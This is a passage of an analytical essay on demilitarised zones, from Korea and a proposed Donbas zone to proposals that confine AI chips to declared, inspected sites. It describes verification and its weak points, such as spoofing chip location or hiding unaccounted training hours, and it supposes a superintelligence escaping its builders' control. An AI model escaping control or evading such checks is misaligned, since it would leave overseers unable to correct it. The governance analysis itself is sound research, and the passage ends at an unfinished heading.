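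Armies buy equipment for finding and destroying targets, but a demilitarised zone needs equipment that is reliable and restrained, and no commercial product suits the terrain. A drone that loses contact with its operator may fly across the ceasefire line, and a faulty machine gun can keep firing after the trigger is released. In an exchange of fire in May 2020, a remotely controlled South Korean gun failed to fire.

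The last is the security dilemma, which has already arisen in Korea. North Korea flew drones into the South in 2014, 2017 and 2022, and after the 2022 flights the South sent its own drones north. In October 2024 South Korean drones dropped leaflets on Pyongyang.

Sensors therefore shorten the detection lag only when the government reading them can tell a breach from a work party. Bosack recommends that the parties write permitted systems into their agreements before deploying them, keep a human in control of anything that can use force, and tell each other what the machines are for. He would accept autonomous operation for fixed cameras. This is sensible, but the first step requires both sides to negotiate, and North Korea has not been answering invitations to talk. South Korea could still limit itself to unarmed, fixed sensors and announce where they are. It would lose little warning by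 doing so, and the North would have less to match.

### Donbas and the Kinburn Spit

Bosack thinks the lessons of Korea would apply to a zone between Russia and Ukraine. At the beginning of December 2026, no such zone existed and the two countries had not agreed on one.

The fullest written version is a 20-point draft that President Volodymyr Zelensky published in December 2025. Ukrainian and Russian forces would both pull back by an agreed distance in the part of Donbas, Ukraine's eastern industrial region, that Ukraine still held. International forces would monitor the area to keep both armies out, and it would become a free economic zone. Ukrainians would have to approve the plan in a referendum after a ceasefire of at least 60 days, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha (2026). Censor.NET's *Zelenskyy for first time considered possibility of withdrawing troops from Donbas* (2025)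 reports that Ukraine would leave only if Russia did the same, which Russia had not accepted.

In October 2026 Zelensky said the United States had proposed a buffer or demilitarised zone on both sides of the line of contact in Donbas. It had also proposed demilitarising part of the Kinburn Spit, which could remain under Ukrainian control. He had been ready to discuss the Kinburn proposal as a compromise, but there had been no further progress on territory, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. proposed demilitarized zones in Donbas and on Kinburn Spit* (2026). He did not say who would monitor either place.

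Ukraine has good reason to treat the two places differently. The Kinburn Spit is a narrow strip of sand at the mouth of the Dnipro, and whoever has guns there can close the sea route to the ports of Mykolaiv and Kherson. Russia occupied it in 2022. Ukrainian troops raised their flag there in June 2026, though their navy considers it too early to call the spit liberated. Ukraine mainly needs to keep Russian guns off the spit, and a reliable ban would do that without requiring Ukraine to give up much.

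In Donbas, Ukraine relies on towns it has been fortifying since 2014. If both armies left, Russian troops could return by road within hours, while Ukraine would have to retake or rebuild its defences. An equal withdrawal would therefore shift military power sharply towards Russia. Ukraine has argued that giving up land there would only encourage a new attack. Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) cites a source close to Zelensky's office who said there was a consensus against ceding territory.

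President Vladimir Putin objects for other reasons. He calls the land part of "historical Russia", so he does not accept that Ukraine would be conceding anything. He also wants a final settlement of security questions, not one that results from a pause in the fighting. Moscow's opposition to European security forces is another major obstacle, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Is Ready for a Front-Line Ceasefire. What Stands in the Way?* (2026). Without foreign troops, Ukraine would have to rely on Russia's restraint or on its own ability to respond quickly.

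President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus claimed in November 2026 that Russia, Ukraine and the United States had once agreed on a demilitarised zone, but that the deal collapsed after a drone attack on one of Putin's residences on 29 December 2025. His account is doubtful, because Ukraine denied making any such attack and reports from that month describe a draft that Russia had not accepted.

The American position may also be changing. In mid-November 2026 Zelensky said that Washington had raised a plan for the Donetsk and Luhansk regions for the first time. The Irish Times' *Ukraine Donbas ask signals potential shift in Washington's negotiation tactics* (2026) describes this as a possible change of tactics. Talks in Abu Dhabi that month produced no concrete agreement. On 29 November Zelensky offered a ceasefire along the current front line, while Russia still demanded that Ukraine cede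 Donbas, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine ready for ceasefire along current front line, Zelensky says* (2026).

A demilitarised zone 4 kilometres wide, like Korea's, would not keep the Russian and Ukrainian armies out of each other's range, because their drones regularly strike much further than that behind the front. A wider zone would protect soldiers better, but it would also include more of the fortified towns that Ukraine is least willing to leave.

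## What comparisons of many agreements show

The Korean armistice has lasted 73 years, while the demilitarised strip on the Golan lost its protection in a day. Cases like these can't show whether demilitarised zones usually help, because the armies, allies and terrain were different in each. The political scientists Virginia Page Fortna and William Lippert have each compared many agreements, and their results differ.

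### Peace after a ceasefire

In *Scraps of Paper?*, Fortna (2003) asked why peace lasts after some wars and breaks down after others. She used hazard analysis, which estimates the chance that war will resume in a given period if it has not already resumed. The method can include ceasefires that are still holding, because each counts as having lasted at least until the study ended.

Small differences in yearly risk add up over time. In a hypothetical example, a ceasefire with a 5% chance of collapsing each year has about a 36% chance of lasting 20 years. If a demilitarised zone halved the yearly risk, that chance would rise to about 60%.

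Fortna found that stronger agreements made peace last longer. The measures that affected how long it lasted included demilitarised zones, explicit guarantees from third parties, peacekeepers and joint commissions to settle disputes. She argues that such measures change incentives, reduce uncertainty about intentions and keep accidents under control. A demilitarised zone could plausibly do all three.

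It is harder to say how much a zone would achieve alone, because agreements often combine these measures. The Golan agreement, for example, combined an empty strip with peacekeepers and limits on the forces behind it. Fortna (2004), in *Interstate Peacekeeping*, separately examines how peacekeeping works and what difference it makes. Lippert (2024), in *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, cites her as concluding that narrow ceasefires and agreements that deal only with arms control "do not help maintain the peace". That fits her result for demilitarised zones if the zones work mainly as part of a larger package, or if by arms control she meant limits on weapons.

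### Hard cases and easy cases

One objection is that strong agreements only reflect how likely peace already was. Two governments tired of fighting may readily agree to a demilitarised zone, in which case peace would have lasted without it.

Fortna controlled statistically for other factors that affect whether war resumes, including how decisive the victory was, how destructive the war was and how strong each side was. In *Peace Time*, her book on ceasefires, she also found that states usually make stronger agreements where peace is hardest to keep. If so, a simple comparison would make demilitarised zones look less useful than they are.

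Suppose there are 50 hard cases and 50 easy ones. In the hard cases, war resumes 60% of the time without a demilitarised zone and 40% with one. In the easy cases, it resumes 20% of the time without a zone and 10% with one. If 40 of the hard cases and 10 of the easy ones have zones, war resumes in 34% of cases with a zone and 28% of those without. Zones would appear to do harm, although they reduce the risk in both groups. If 10 of the hard cases and 40 of the easy ones have zones instead, the figures are 16% and 52%, which greatly exaggerates the benefit.

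Her answer greatly weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Researchers can control only for differences they can observe, and a government's plans are often secret. A government planning to attack again in five years will probably refuse a wide strip. When war resumes, the missing strip will look like a cause, although the plan to attack explains both the refusal and the war. Governments are also more likely to accept a zone on ground they can spare, and neither the cost of the last war nor the balance of forces shows which ground that is.

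### Lippert's European agreements

Lippert compared 22 agreements between rivals in Europe, from the peace treaties of 1919 to the Minsk agreement of 2015 on eastern Ukraine. He scored each from 0 to 1 for success and for four conditions:

- whether the parties delegated work such as monitoring or enforcement to an outside body
- whether the agreement put numerical limits on national forces
- whether it demilitarised an area
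- whether it involved rival great powers

He then used *qualitative comparative analysis*, which groups cases by their combination of conditions and identifies the combinations associated with success. A condition is *sufficient* if every case that has it succeeds, and *necessary* if every case that succeeds has it. In practice, researchers allow some exceptions. The method suits samples too small for ordinary statistics, and it can identify several combinations that lead to the same result.

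Thirteen agreements succeeded fully, five succeeded partly and four failed. No condition was necessary for success. The agreements on Svalbard, Åland and the Turkish Straits succeeded with little or no delegation, despite rivalry between great powers. Agreements between great powers that limited national forces without delegation did badly, including the naval treaties of the 1930s and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

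In the conclusion to his 2025 thesis, Lippert describes a set of 19 agreements, although his chapter on the subject uses 22. He concludes that delegation was sufficient but not necessary for success, that great-power rivalry did not consistently lead to failure, and that demilitarising an area had no causal relationship with success. His article, however, calls demilitarisation sufficient for success.

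In the article's table of 22 agreements, those that demilitarised an area have an average success score of 0.76, and the others 0.50. Lippert's figures in the online appendix imply a set of 19 agreements, in which the averages are almost equal, at 0.65 for the 11 that demilitarised an area and 0.63 for the other eight. A few changes to the list or the scores therefore seem to account for the fairly large difference in the table, and neither result is strong evidence about demilitarisation.

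The result for delegation also needs care. The table below counts how many of the 22 agreements Lippert scored as fully successful.

| Type of agreement | With delegation | With little or no delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Demilitarises an area | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Does not demilitarise an area | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 |

Delegation was not sufficient for success in these data, because the Minsk agreement had full delegation and failed. It also made little difference among the agreements that demilitarised an area. Most of its apparent benefit comes from the other six agreements. The four of these without delegation were all between rival great powers and the two with it were not, so great-power rivalry could explain the difference in outcomes equally well. In another chapter of his thesis, Lippert measured delegation on a nine-point scale and found only a weak correlation with success.

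Lippert concludes that delegation would be important in any future agreement between NATO and Russia. In *European conventional arms control past and future*, he suggests that the European Union prepare for rigorous monitoring. His results support this advice better for limits on tanks and aircraft than for demilitarised territory.

Contrary to his expectations, agreements that demilitarised an area without delegation or national limits succeeded when great powers were rivals and did poorly when they were not. But both agreements that did poorly, from 1920 and 1940, were between Finland and Soviet Russia, so they may show only that a small state had trouble keeping the peace with a much stronger neighbour. Two of the four successful agreements concern the same straits.

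### Why the two findings can both be right

Fortna compared ceasefires that had demilitarised zones with ceasefires that did not. Every agreement in Lippert's sample controls arms in some way, and five of the six without a demilitarised area limit national forces instead. Lippert's comparison therefore tests demilitarisation against other kinds of arms control, not against having no arms control. A demilitarised zone could make peace last longer after a war and still work no better than a limit on tanks.

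The methods also test for different effects. If a zone cut the chance of a new war from 60% to 30%, hazard analysis could detect a large benefit. Under Lippert's method, the zone would not be sufficient for success, because 30% of the agreements with a zone would still fail.

The samples differ as well. Fortna studied peace after wars, including those over Kashmir and between Israel and Syria. Lippert's sample includes peacetime agreements but excludes regions he considers too loosely connected to European institutions and history, so it omits Korea, Sinai and Antarctica. Ten of his 22 agreements date from 1940 or earlier, before the United Nations existed to send peacekeepers.

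Lippert and Fortna both judge success mainly by whether war followed, so neither directly measures whether a territory stayed demilitarised. Lippert gives full marks even to the 1936 Straits convention, which ended demilitarisation there. He also gives full marks to the peace treaties after the Second World War, though he attributes their success mostly to causes other than arms control. The 2008 ceasefire in Georgia counts as a success because fighting has not resumed, although disputes persist and Russia controls the territory it wants. Fortna's measure would count a peace as lasting even if two armies filled the demilitarised zone with guard posts.

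Fazal studies yet another outcome, the survival of whole countries, and finds that buffer states are especially likely to disappear. This suggests that land between rivals can attract an invasion, but Fortna's zones usually separate armies that have already fought to a halt. Each army is also close enough to respond if the other enters the zone.

### Agreements that change little

In a separate part of Lippert's thesis, Lippert and Jordan Becker examined 29 European agreements since 1918 to find out when the stronger side accepts a loss of relative military power. In 22 of them, the stronger side accepted no loss, and the agreement kept the existing balance or followed the existing battle lines. None of the agreements put the weaker side ahead.

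Lippert and Becker expected the stronger side to give up some of its advantage only if it could not easily afford to keep it. Even then, they expected no change if the wider political situation was unstable and the military balance was stable. Their model predicted 23 of the 29 outcomes correctly. Two of its six errors concerned demilitarised islands, Svalbard and the eastern Aegean, where it predicted a change in the balance that did not happen. In three other cases, the stronger side accepted a loss that the model had not predicted. Lippert and Becker think it could do so because the agreements did not limit other parts of its military strength.

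This supports the suspicion of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that many treaties require little of the states that sign them. But a treaty can preserve the existing balance and still require a sacrifice. If two equally strong states both leave an island empty, the balance between them stays the same, yet each may have given up a base it wanted. The figure of 22 out of 29 shows that states rarely sign away an advantage, but not how much they wanted the territory they agreed to leave alone.

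### The missing measure

Neither author measured whether a party came to need the territory more while the agreement was in force. Lippert scored great-power rivalry when the parties signed or when the agreement took effect, and left later changes, such as shifts in the military balance, to future research. Fortna controlled for the last war and for relative strength, but these controls don't measure what an army could do from a particular strip of land.

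Three of Lippert's cases suggest that this gap matters. The agreements on Kosovo, Georgia and eastern Ukraine all involved outside monitors, a demilitarised area and rivalry between Russia and NATO, but only the Ukrainian one failed. Lippert suggests that Russia may have seen keeping Georgia out of NATO as important but not critical, and any loss of influence in Ukraine as a threat to its core security. That may be right, but after the event almost any breach can look like the result of a pressing need.

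A better test would follow each demilitarised territory year by year and record whether its owner or a rival sent in forces. Researchers would estimate the territory's use value and denial value separately each year. They could base these estimates on the range of the rival's weapons, the forces it kept nearby, the loss of other bases, and military plans written before any breach. They should not rely on the reasons a government gave for breaking the rule, since Gorchakov cited defence in 1870 but seems to have acted largely for prestige. The people making the estimates should also not know what happened next, though that would be hard to arrange for famous cases like the Rhineland.

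The test would also need similar territories that no treaty restricts, such as Gotland as a comparison for Åland. If the need for both islands rose equally and soldiers arrived on Gotland much sooner, that would be evidence that the treaty restrained Finland. If they arrived on both at the same time, the treaty probably made little difference. Researchers could also see whether restraint lasted longer where guarantors were ready to act or where a rival could retaliate quickly.

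History may not provide enough cases for that last step. Suppose researchers followed 30 territories for an average of 40 years, giving 1,200 yearly observations, and the need was high in 60 of them. If the chance of a breach was 10% in those years and 1% in the others, they would expect about 6 breaches in the high-need years and 11 in the rest. That would be good evidence that need matters. But if half the high-need years had a willing guarantor, and two breaches occurred in those years and four in the other half, chance could easily explain the difference. Many of the high-need years would also fall in the two world wars, so they would not be independent tests.

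## Proposals to confine computing power to declared and inspected sites

Some researchers want rival states to restrict advanced computers much as earlier treaties restricted soldiers on Åland or in Sinai. Their proposals concern *compute*, the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI systems. States would keep large groups of chips only at declared sites, where rivals could check how they were used. The usual aim is to delay *superintelligence*, AI that is much more capable than people at all intellectual tasks, until someone knows how to make it safe.

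No existing regime confines computing power to declared and inspected sites. The main proposals for one take most of their precedents from nuclear and chemical arms control, and none appears to use the word "demilitarised". But they resemble demilitarised regimes in structure, because they combine a binding rule about what states may keep and where with inspections and a planned response to a breach.

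### Why compute resembles territory

Compute is more like territory than any other input to an advanced AI system. Researchers can carry an algorithm across a border in their heads, and anyone can copy data. A large data centre stays where it was built, uses vast amounts of electricity and needs elaborate cooling, as Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) expect the biggest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion on such facilities this year, about 2% of the country's economic output.

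Inspectors can also count chips. A leading AI chip, Nvidia's H100, costs about $40,000, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, so ordinary laptops and phones do not contain one. Few companies can make such chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to make these processors.

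Existing chips are harder to find in small groups. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 H100 chips is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about a site with 1,000, and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite hard to find.

*If you can't trust, then verify* compares chips to fissile material, the scarce ingredient of nuclear weapons, because tracking either would cover most of the danger. The comparison holds only while AI developers need so many chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two thirds each year. At that rate, a model that took 3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train in 2025 would take about 10²² just over five years later, which 16 H100s could perform in a week.

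Developers might also spread one training run over many small sites. The largest successful attempt so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of leading models, but a state that wanted to cheat would have more reason to try.

A data centre is useful in peacetime, unlike an empty strip of land, so most proposals let the chips keep running but restrict what they do, as the Antarctic Treaty allows soldiers on the continent but restricts what they do there.

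### What inspectors would check

Inspectors would have to confirm where the chips are and then find out what they are being used for. They could start confirming locations with existing methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes foreign inspectors visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none are removed. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites.

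A chip could also report its position by exchanging signals with servers around the world. The delay in each reply would indicate roughly how far the chip was from that server. But the chip would have to identify itself with a secret digital key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Inspectors could check what the chips are doing by adding up the hours each chip has run. The operator would declare each task, and inspectors would repeat some of them in a data centre that both sides trusted. They would then work out whether the unexplained hours were enough for a banned training run.

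A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for all but 2.5% of them, 180,000 chip-hours remain unaccounted for. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the smallest training run that their draft agreement would ban for a new model takes about 280,000 chip-hours. One month's unaccounted-for hours are too few to hide that run, but two months' are enough, so inspectors would have to keep a running total. The draft's limit on further training of older models is ten times lower, so one month's unaccounted-for hours could hide a breach of that limit.

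Another method is to limit how fast chips can communicate. During training, chips exchange far more data than they do during *inference*, when a finished model answers its users. Inspectors could let 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. The group could still serve users but could not efficiently join a larger training run.

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or FlexHEG, would build part of the inspection into the computing hardware. A secure processor beside each AI chip could save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared task and control which other chips it communicated with. The enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering. A rival would learn whether the owner was following the rules without seeing the owner's code or data. This would ease the trade-off between transparency and security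 that Coe and Vaynman describe, which is worse in a data centre that holds many secrets than on an empty strip of land.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on hardware controls in general and expected good ones to take another two to five years. Until then, states would have to admit human inspectors or switch off the chips that nobody could check.

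Rules about where AI chips may be kept could make inspections easier, as the ban on tanks does in the part of Sinai nearest Israel. Scher and colleagues want states to avoid keeping AI chips alongside other computers. They cite the 1991 START I treaty, which kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites for the same reason. A rule closer to a demilitarised zone would also ban data centres on military bases, where foreign inspectors are least welcome, and at hidden or hardened sites.

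The draft agreement doesn't go that far. It allows more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, such as those run by armies and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues admit that other states may find this unfair. A suspicious rival would probably also worry most about these sites, since its inspectors would have less access to them.

### What would hold each proposal together

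The table sorts four proposals by whether they rely on outside enforcement or mutual retaliation.

| Proposal | Where the chips would be | Who would respond to a breach | What would mainly hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft (2025) | Declared national sites | A coalition led by the United States and China | Outside enforcement for most states, mutual retaliation between the two leaders |
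| Mutual assured AI malfunction (2025) | National sites, preferably far from cities | The rival that feels threatened | Mutual retaliation |
| Plan A (2026) | Licensed sites that the rival can audit | The other great power | Mutual retaliation |
| Multi-sovereign deterrence (2026) | A few sites under an international body | The body, a group of its members or a single state | Both |

### The draft agreement of November 2025

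The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. Scher and colleagues, in the institute's draft agreement, measure training in *floating-point operations* (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs, and measure groups of chips by the number of H100 chips that would match their speed.

| Limit | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chips outside declared sites | 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 in 2025 | Larger groups must be in declared, monitored facilities |
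| Monitored training | More than 10²² FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run in advance |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement | More than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| All other training | More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Unmonitored chips would therefore be enough for small training runs but too slow for a banned one to be practical. A run between those two sizes would need written approval, given at the site, from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

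States would have 120 days to gather their larger groups of chips in declared facilities and register them, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller groups might have to move their chips into a larger facility and use them remotely. The draft suggests inspectors should be able to reach any site from an international airport within 12 hours, which would keep the detection lag short at declared sites. States would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

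The draft also restricts research into more efficient training, since limits on chips would otherwise become easier to evade each year. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative. They think perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, so governments could check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

If a state worked towards superintelligence anyway, the coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt the project. Gathering chips at known sites would make them easier to disable. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text, makes destroying the chips the last resort. The draft is offered as an illustration and states that it was not written by policymakers.

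The United States and China would act as guarantors, enforcing the agreement on most countries from outside, but no stronger power could enforce it on those two. They would initially be the only members of its Executive Council, which approves inspections of suspicious sites and acts only by consensus, so each could apparently block an inspection of itself. The Åland convention of 1921 denied an accused state that veto. The draft agreement partly compensates for the veto by supporting each country's own intelligence gathering.

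Scher and colleagues discuss the objection that a state could break out quickly because the chips would still exist, whereas a cheat might need a decade or more to rebuild if states dismantled the chips and the factories that make them. They reply that strong verification and the will to enforce the rules should be enough, and that keeping the chips would let people go on using existing AI. Their answer depends heavily on the will to enforce. France saw German troops enter the Rhineland in 1936 and did not use force to remove them, so early detection would help only if the coalition had decided beforehand what it was prepared to do.

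Others find the limits far too strict. They note that the largest training runs have used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP without causing a catastrophe, and that 16 H100s would need about a thousand years to match one. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous, and that better algorithms get more capability from the same amount of computing.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) expresses doubt that traditional arms control suits AI as capable as people, and proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian uses. Scher and colleagues would largely avoid that distinction, because their limits on training apply whatever the model is for. But they concede that governments still lack the political will for such an agreement, and suggest building up to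 it in stages.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, in March 2025. They expect a great power to disable a rival's AI project, covertly at first and by force if necessary, before the rival can gain a decisive lead. Because each power knows this, each should hold back. The basic version needs no treaty, though Hendrycks and his co-authors think that states would have to take care to keep it stable.

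They advise states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, to let rivals see what their data centres are doing, and to build them far from cities. A threat to disable a data centre is more believable if few people would be hurt. By the same reasoning, hiding or hardening a site would weaken deterrence even if its owner only wanted to protect it. Scher and colleagues left remote siting out of their draft, arguing that states could probably shut data centres down without much collateral damage and that many are already near cities.

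Stopping a project mainly denies the state what it hoped to gain, so the threat of being stopped must be very reliable to deter it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state would gain 100 if it succeeded and lose 20 if it failed. It would try unless it thought its rival had more than a five-in-six chance of stopping it. If the rival added a further penalty, so that the state would lose 100 by failing, any chance above one in two would deter it.

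Critics doubt that states could achieve such odds. A rival would have to notice the project in time, decide that it had crossed a line nobody has defined, and disable enough of it to matter. Disabling it would be harder if the work were spread over many sites or relied mostly on better algorithms. *Refining MAIM*, a paper listed by Longterm Wiki, is about what would have to change for the idea to meet the conditions for deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens a response after an attack, but under MAIM a response may be useless once the project has succeeded.

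Supporters reply that a vague line can still deter, because a state that doesn't know where the line is has reason to keep well back. A vague line also doesn't commit anyone to escalate automatically. Supporters also argue that foreign governments can learn about a major project from the many people who work on it. That is plausible now but will be less so if AI systems take over most of the research. *5 Plan A scenarios* notes in MAIM's favour that nuclear deterrence is familiar and has held.

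### Plan A and the rival's off switch

Plan A is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published it in July 2026. The group's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers believe that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready.

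*Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would then trace existing chips and move them to licensed data centres called whitesites, where each government could audit the other. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a state that hid the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage from them.

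If a country owned 10 million H100-equivalents, even 1.5% of them would be 150,000. If these worked together as efficiently as a group of 16, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the draft agreement's ban begins, in under two hours. The AI Futures Project can tolerate that risk only because it thinks dangerous AI takes far more computation than the draft agreement would allow.

If the deal broke down, the two countries would destroy the compute they had added since it began. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes kill switches controlled by the rival as one way to do this. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes American data centres in Mongolia whose chips need encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep running. China could respond to a breach almost immediately by stopping the messages.

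Forethought explains why the plan needs a way to destroy new chips. The stock of chips would keep growing while the deal slowed AI research. If the deal then collapsed, researchers could suddenly use all of them, and AI might advance much faster than it would have without a deal. Forethought calls this "dry tinder". The faster progress would matter little if AI were already 99% likely to cause human extinction without a deal. But if that risk were 10%, partly because a shortage of compute would have slowed progress, the deal could make things much worse. Destroying the new chips would solve this problem, but only if the switches still worked after the two governments had fallen out.

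*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan describes in detail how each side could watch and destroy the other's compute, but says almost nothing about how they would make decisions. *Introducing Plan A* partly answers this by proposing that both countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same time and rate. They would still need a way to settle disputes over whether a particular model exceeded the limit. Destroying both countries' data centres would be too extreme a response to such a dispute, so small breaches might go unanswered.

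### Many states with a veto over compute

Multi-sovereign deterrence, a proposal from 2026, builds on MAIM but would give more states a way to stop dangerous projects. A new international organisation would gather most frontier compute at a few secure sites, starting with existing data centres, and supervise AI development there. Member states would use the resulting systems for approved purposes. Quotas could eventually give populous countries a larger share of compute than they have now.

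The organisation could punish a breach by cutting off a state's access to the most advanced models, then to all advanced models and finally to general computing power. If it failed to act, a large minority of members, perhaps 30% (six in an organisation of 20 states), could switch off the chips remotely. As a last resort, a single state could attack a site. The sites would be in remote areas to limit the harm.

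This combines outside enforcement with mutual retaliation, so a single veto could not protect an offender. But the low threshold would also let six states halt a lawful project because they disliked its owner or had misread a report, and each additional off switch is one more that an intruder might misuse.

Concentrating so much compute would also give whoever controlled it great power. To guard against this, the proposal would let the organisation use advanced AI only for limited purposes and let states halt its work without its consent. *5 Plan A scenarios* finds that a version with only one shared site would be easy to monitor but hard to govern. States would compete to host the site, some might try to smuggle out better algorithms, and one failure there could endanger everyone. Several sites would reduce these problems but give inspectors more to watch.

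France, Britain and other European countries could start the organisation before the United States and China were ready to join. The model is the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of six countries under a common authority. France proposed it in May 1950, the six signed a treaty in April 1951, and the common market was working by 1953. But West Germany was still under Allied occupation when it signed, and all six were on the same side in the Cold War, so their speed is weak evidence of how quickly the United States and China could agree.

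## Whether limits on computing power could survive a state's need for it

The proposed limits on compute would restrict something that governments already want for their own defence. Like territory, compute has a use value (u) and a denial value (d). But most proposals would let states keep running their chips for ordinary purposes, so u here includes only what a state would gain by breaking the limits.

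### The case that the need is real

Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a state which trains and runs military AI on its own soil keeps control of the models and the data they process. A state that rents computing power abroad could lose access in a crisis, when it needs that power most. It can't stockpile AI as it could oil, because a model that receives no updates soon falls behind.

States also need computing power in peacetime. A garrison on an empty island costs money every year, whereas a 100-megawatt data centre with recent chips can earn nearly $200 million a month. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that a country hosting even a few per cent of the world's compute could seriously harm others by taking it offline, much as oil exporters can.

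They estimate that the United States had about three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025 and China had 14%. They fear that authoritarian governments would use a lead in AI for repression at home and military dominance abroad. They also think a close race would push democracies to neglect safety, so a clear democratic lead would be safer for everyone. A Chinese official could fear American dominance just as much and conclude that China has to catch up. Both governments therefore have a large d, which would favour a mutual limit if they trusted it.

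Owners also need to defend their existing compute. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon cloud data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Brookings reports that the strikes cut power and damaged buildings, and that the fire suppression systems then caused water damage. Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was a target because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

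The attack on commercial cloud sites shows that a government at war may treat its enemy's data centres as military targets and can reach them with cheap weapons. This makes a threat to disable a rival's AI project more believable, which helps any regime that relies on retaliation. Because the sites were commercial, the attack is not evidence that computing power decides wars.

But it also gives owners a defensive reason to scatter or hide their chips, because an enemy would know the location of any declared site. Brookings notes that bunkers, jamming and air defences are expensive and may not stop a sustained attack by drone swarms, so hiding some chips could look like better protection. Inspectors who found a hidden cluster would have trouble telling whether its owner feared drones or was training a banned model.

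### The case that the need is mistaken

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a state which races to build superintelligence for its own safety makes itself less safe. They accept two assumptions that advocates of racing make. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons, and governments understand this and care most about survival. From these assumptions they derive three dangers:

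- **War.** A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project succeeded.
- **Loss of control.** A system able to defeat every army would also threaten the state that built it if it stopped obeying. A decisive lead would probably require very rapid progress, which leaves little time to work out how to control the system.
- **Concentrated power.** The few people in charge of the system would gain the same advantage over their own country, which would make a coup much easier.

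They see no good way to avoid the danger of war. A rival that didn't understand the stakes wouldn't be racing, so there would be no reason to race against it. A project of this size is unlikely to stay secret. A rival might not attack if it expected to win the race, but then the race would be so close that nobody could risk slowing down for safety.

If Katzke and Futerman are right, u for a superintelligence project could be negative once a government counts these risks. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state therefore prefers to hold back if it expects its rival to do so, a situation they call a trust dilemma. With these numbers, it should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even verification that is far from perfect could be good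 enough.

The result depends on a lone racer getting only 2. If a government expected 12, because it was confident it could control the system and doubted that anyone would dare attack, it would do better to race whatever the rival did. The game would then be a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the island game. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, so a confident government could accept much of their reasoning and still race.

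Fear could also start a race that neither government wants. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build one. Its position resembles that of the state that has no use for the island with room for one garrison, but lands first to keep its rival out. Inspections that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision.

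The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Phillips-Robins and colleagues discuss AI throughout the economy and the armed forces, while Katzke and Futerman concede that limits on AI in general would probably fail and would ban only projects aimed at superintelligence. A government could therefore believe both that it needs many chips and that it should not use them to build superintelligence. But training a better military or commercial model may also bring superintelligence closer, so any limit is likely to forbid some work that governments value.

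### How quickly others would have to respond

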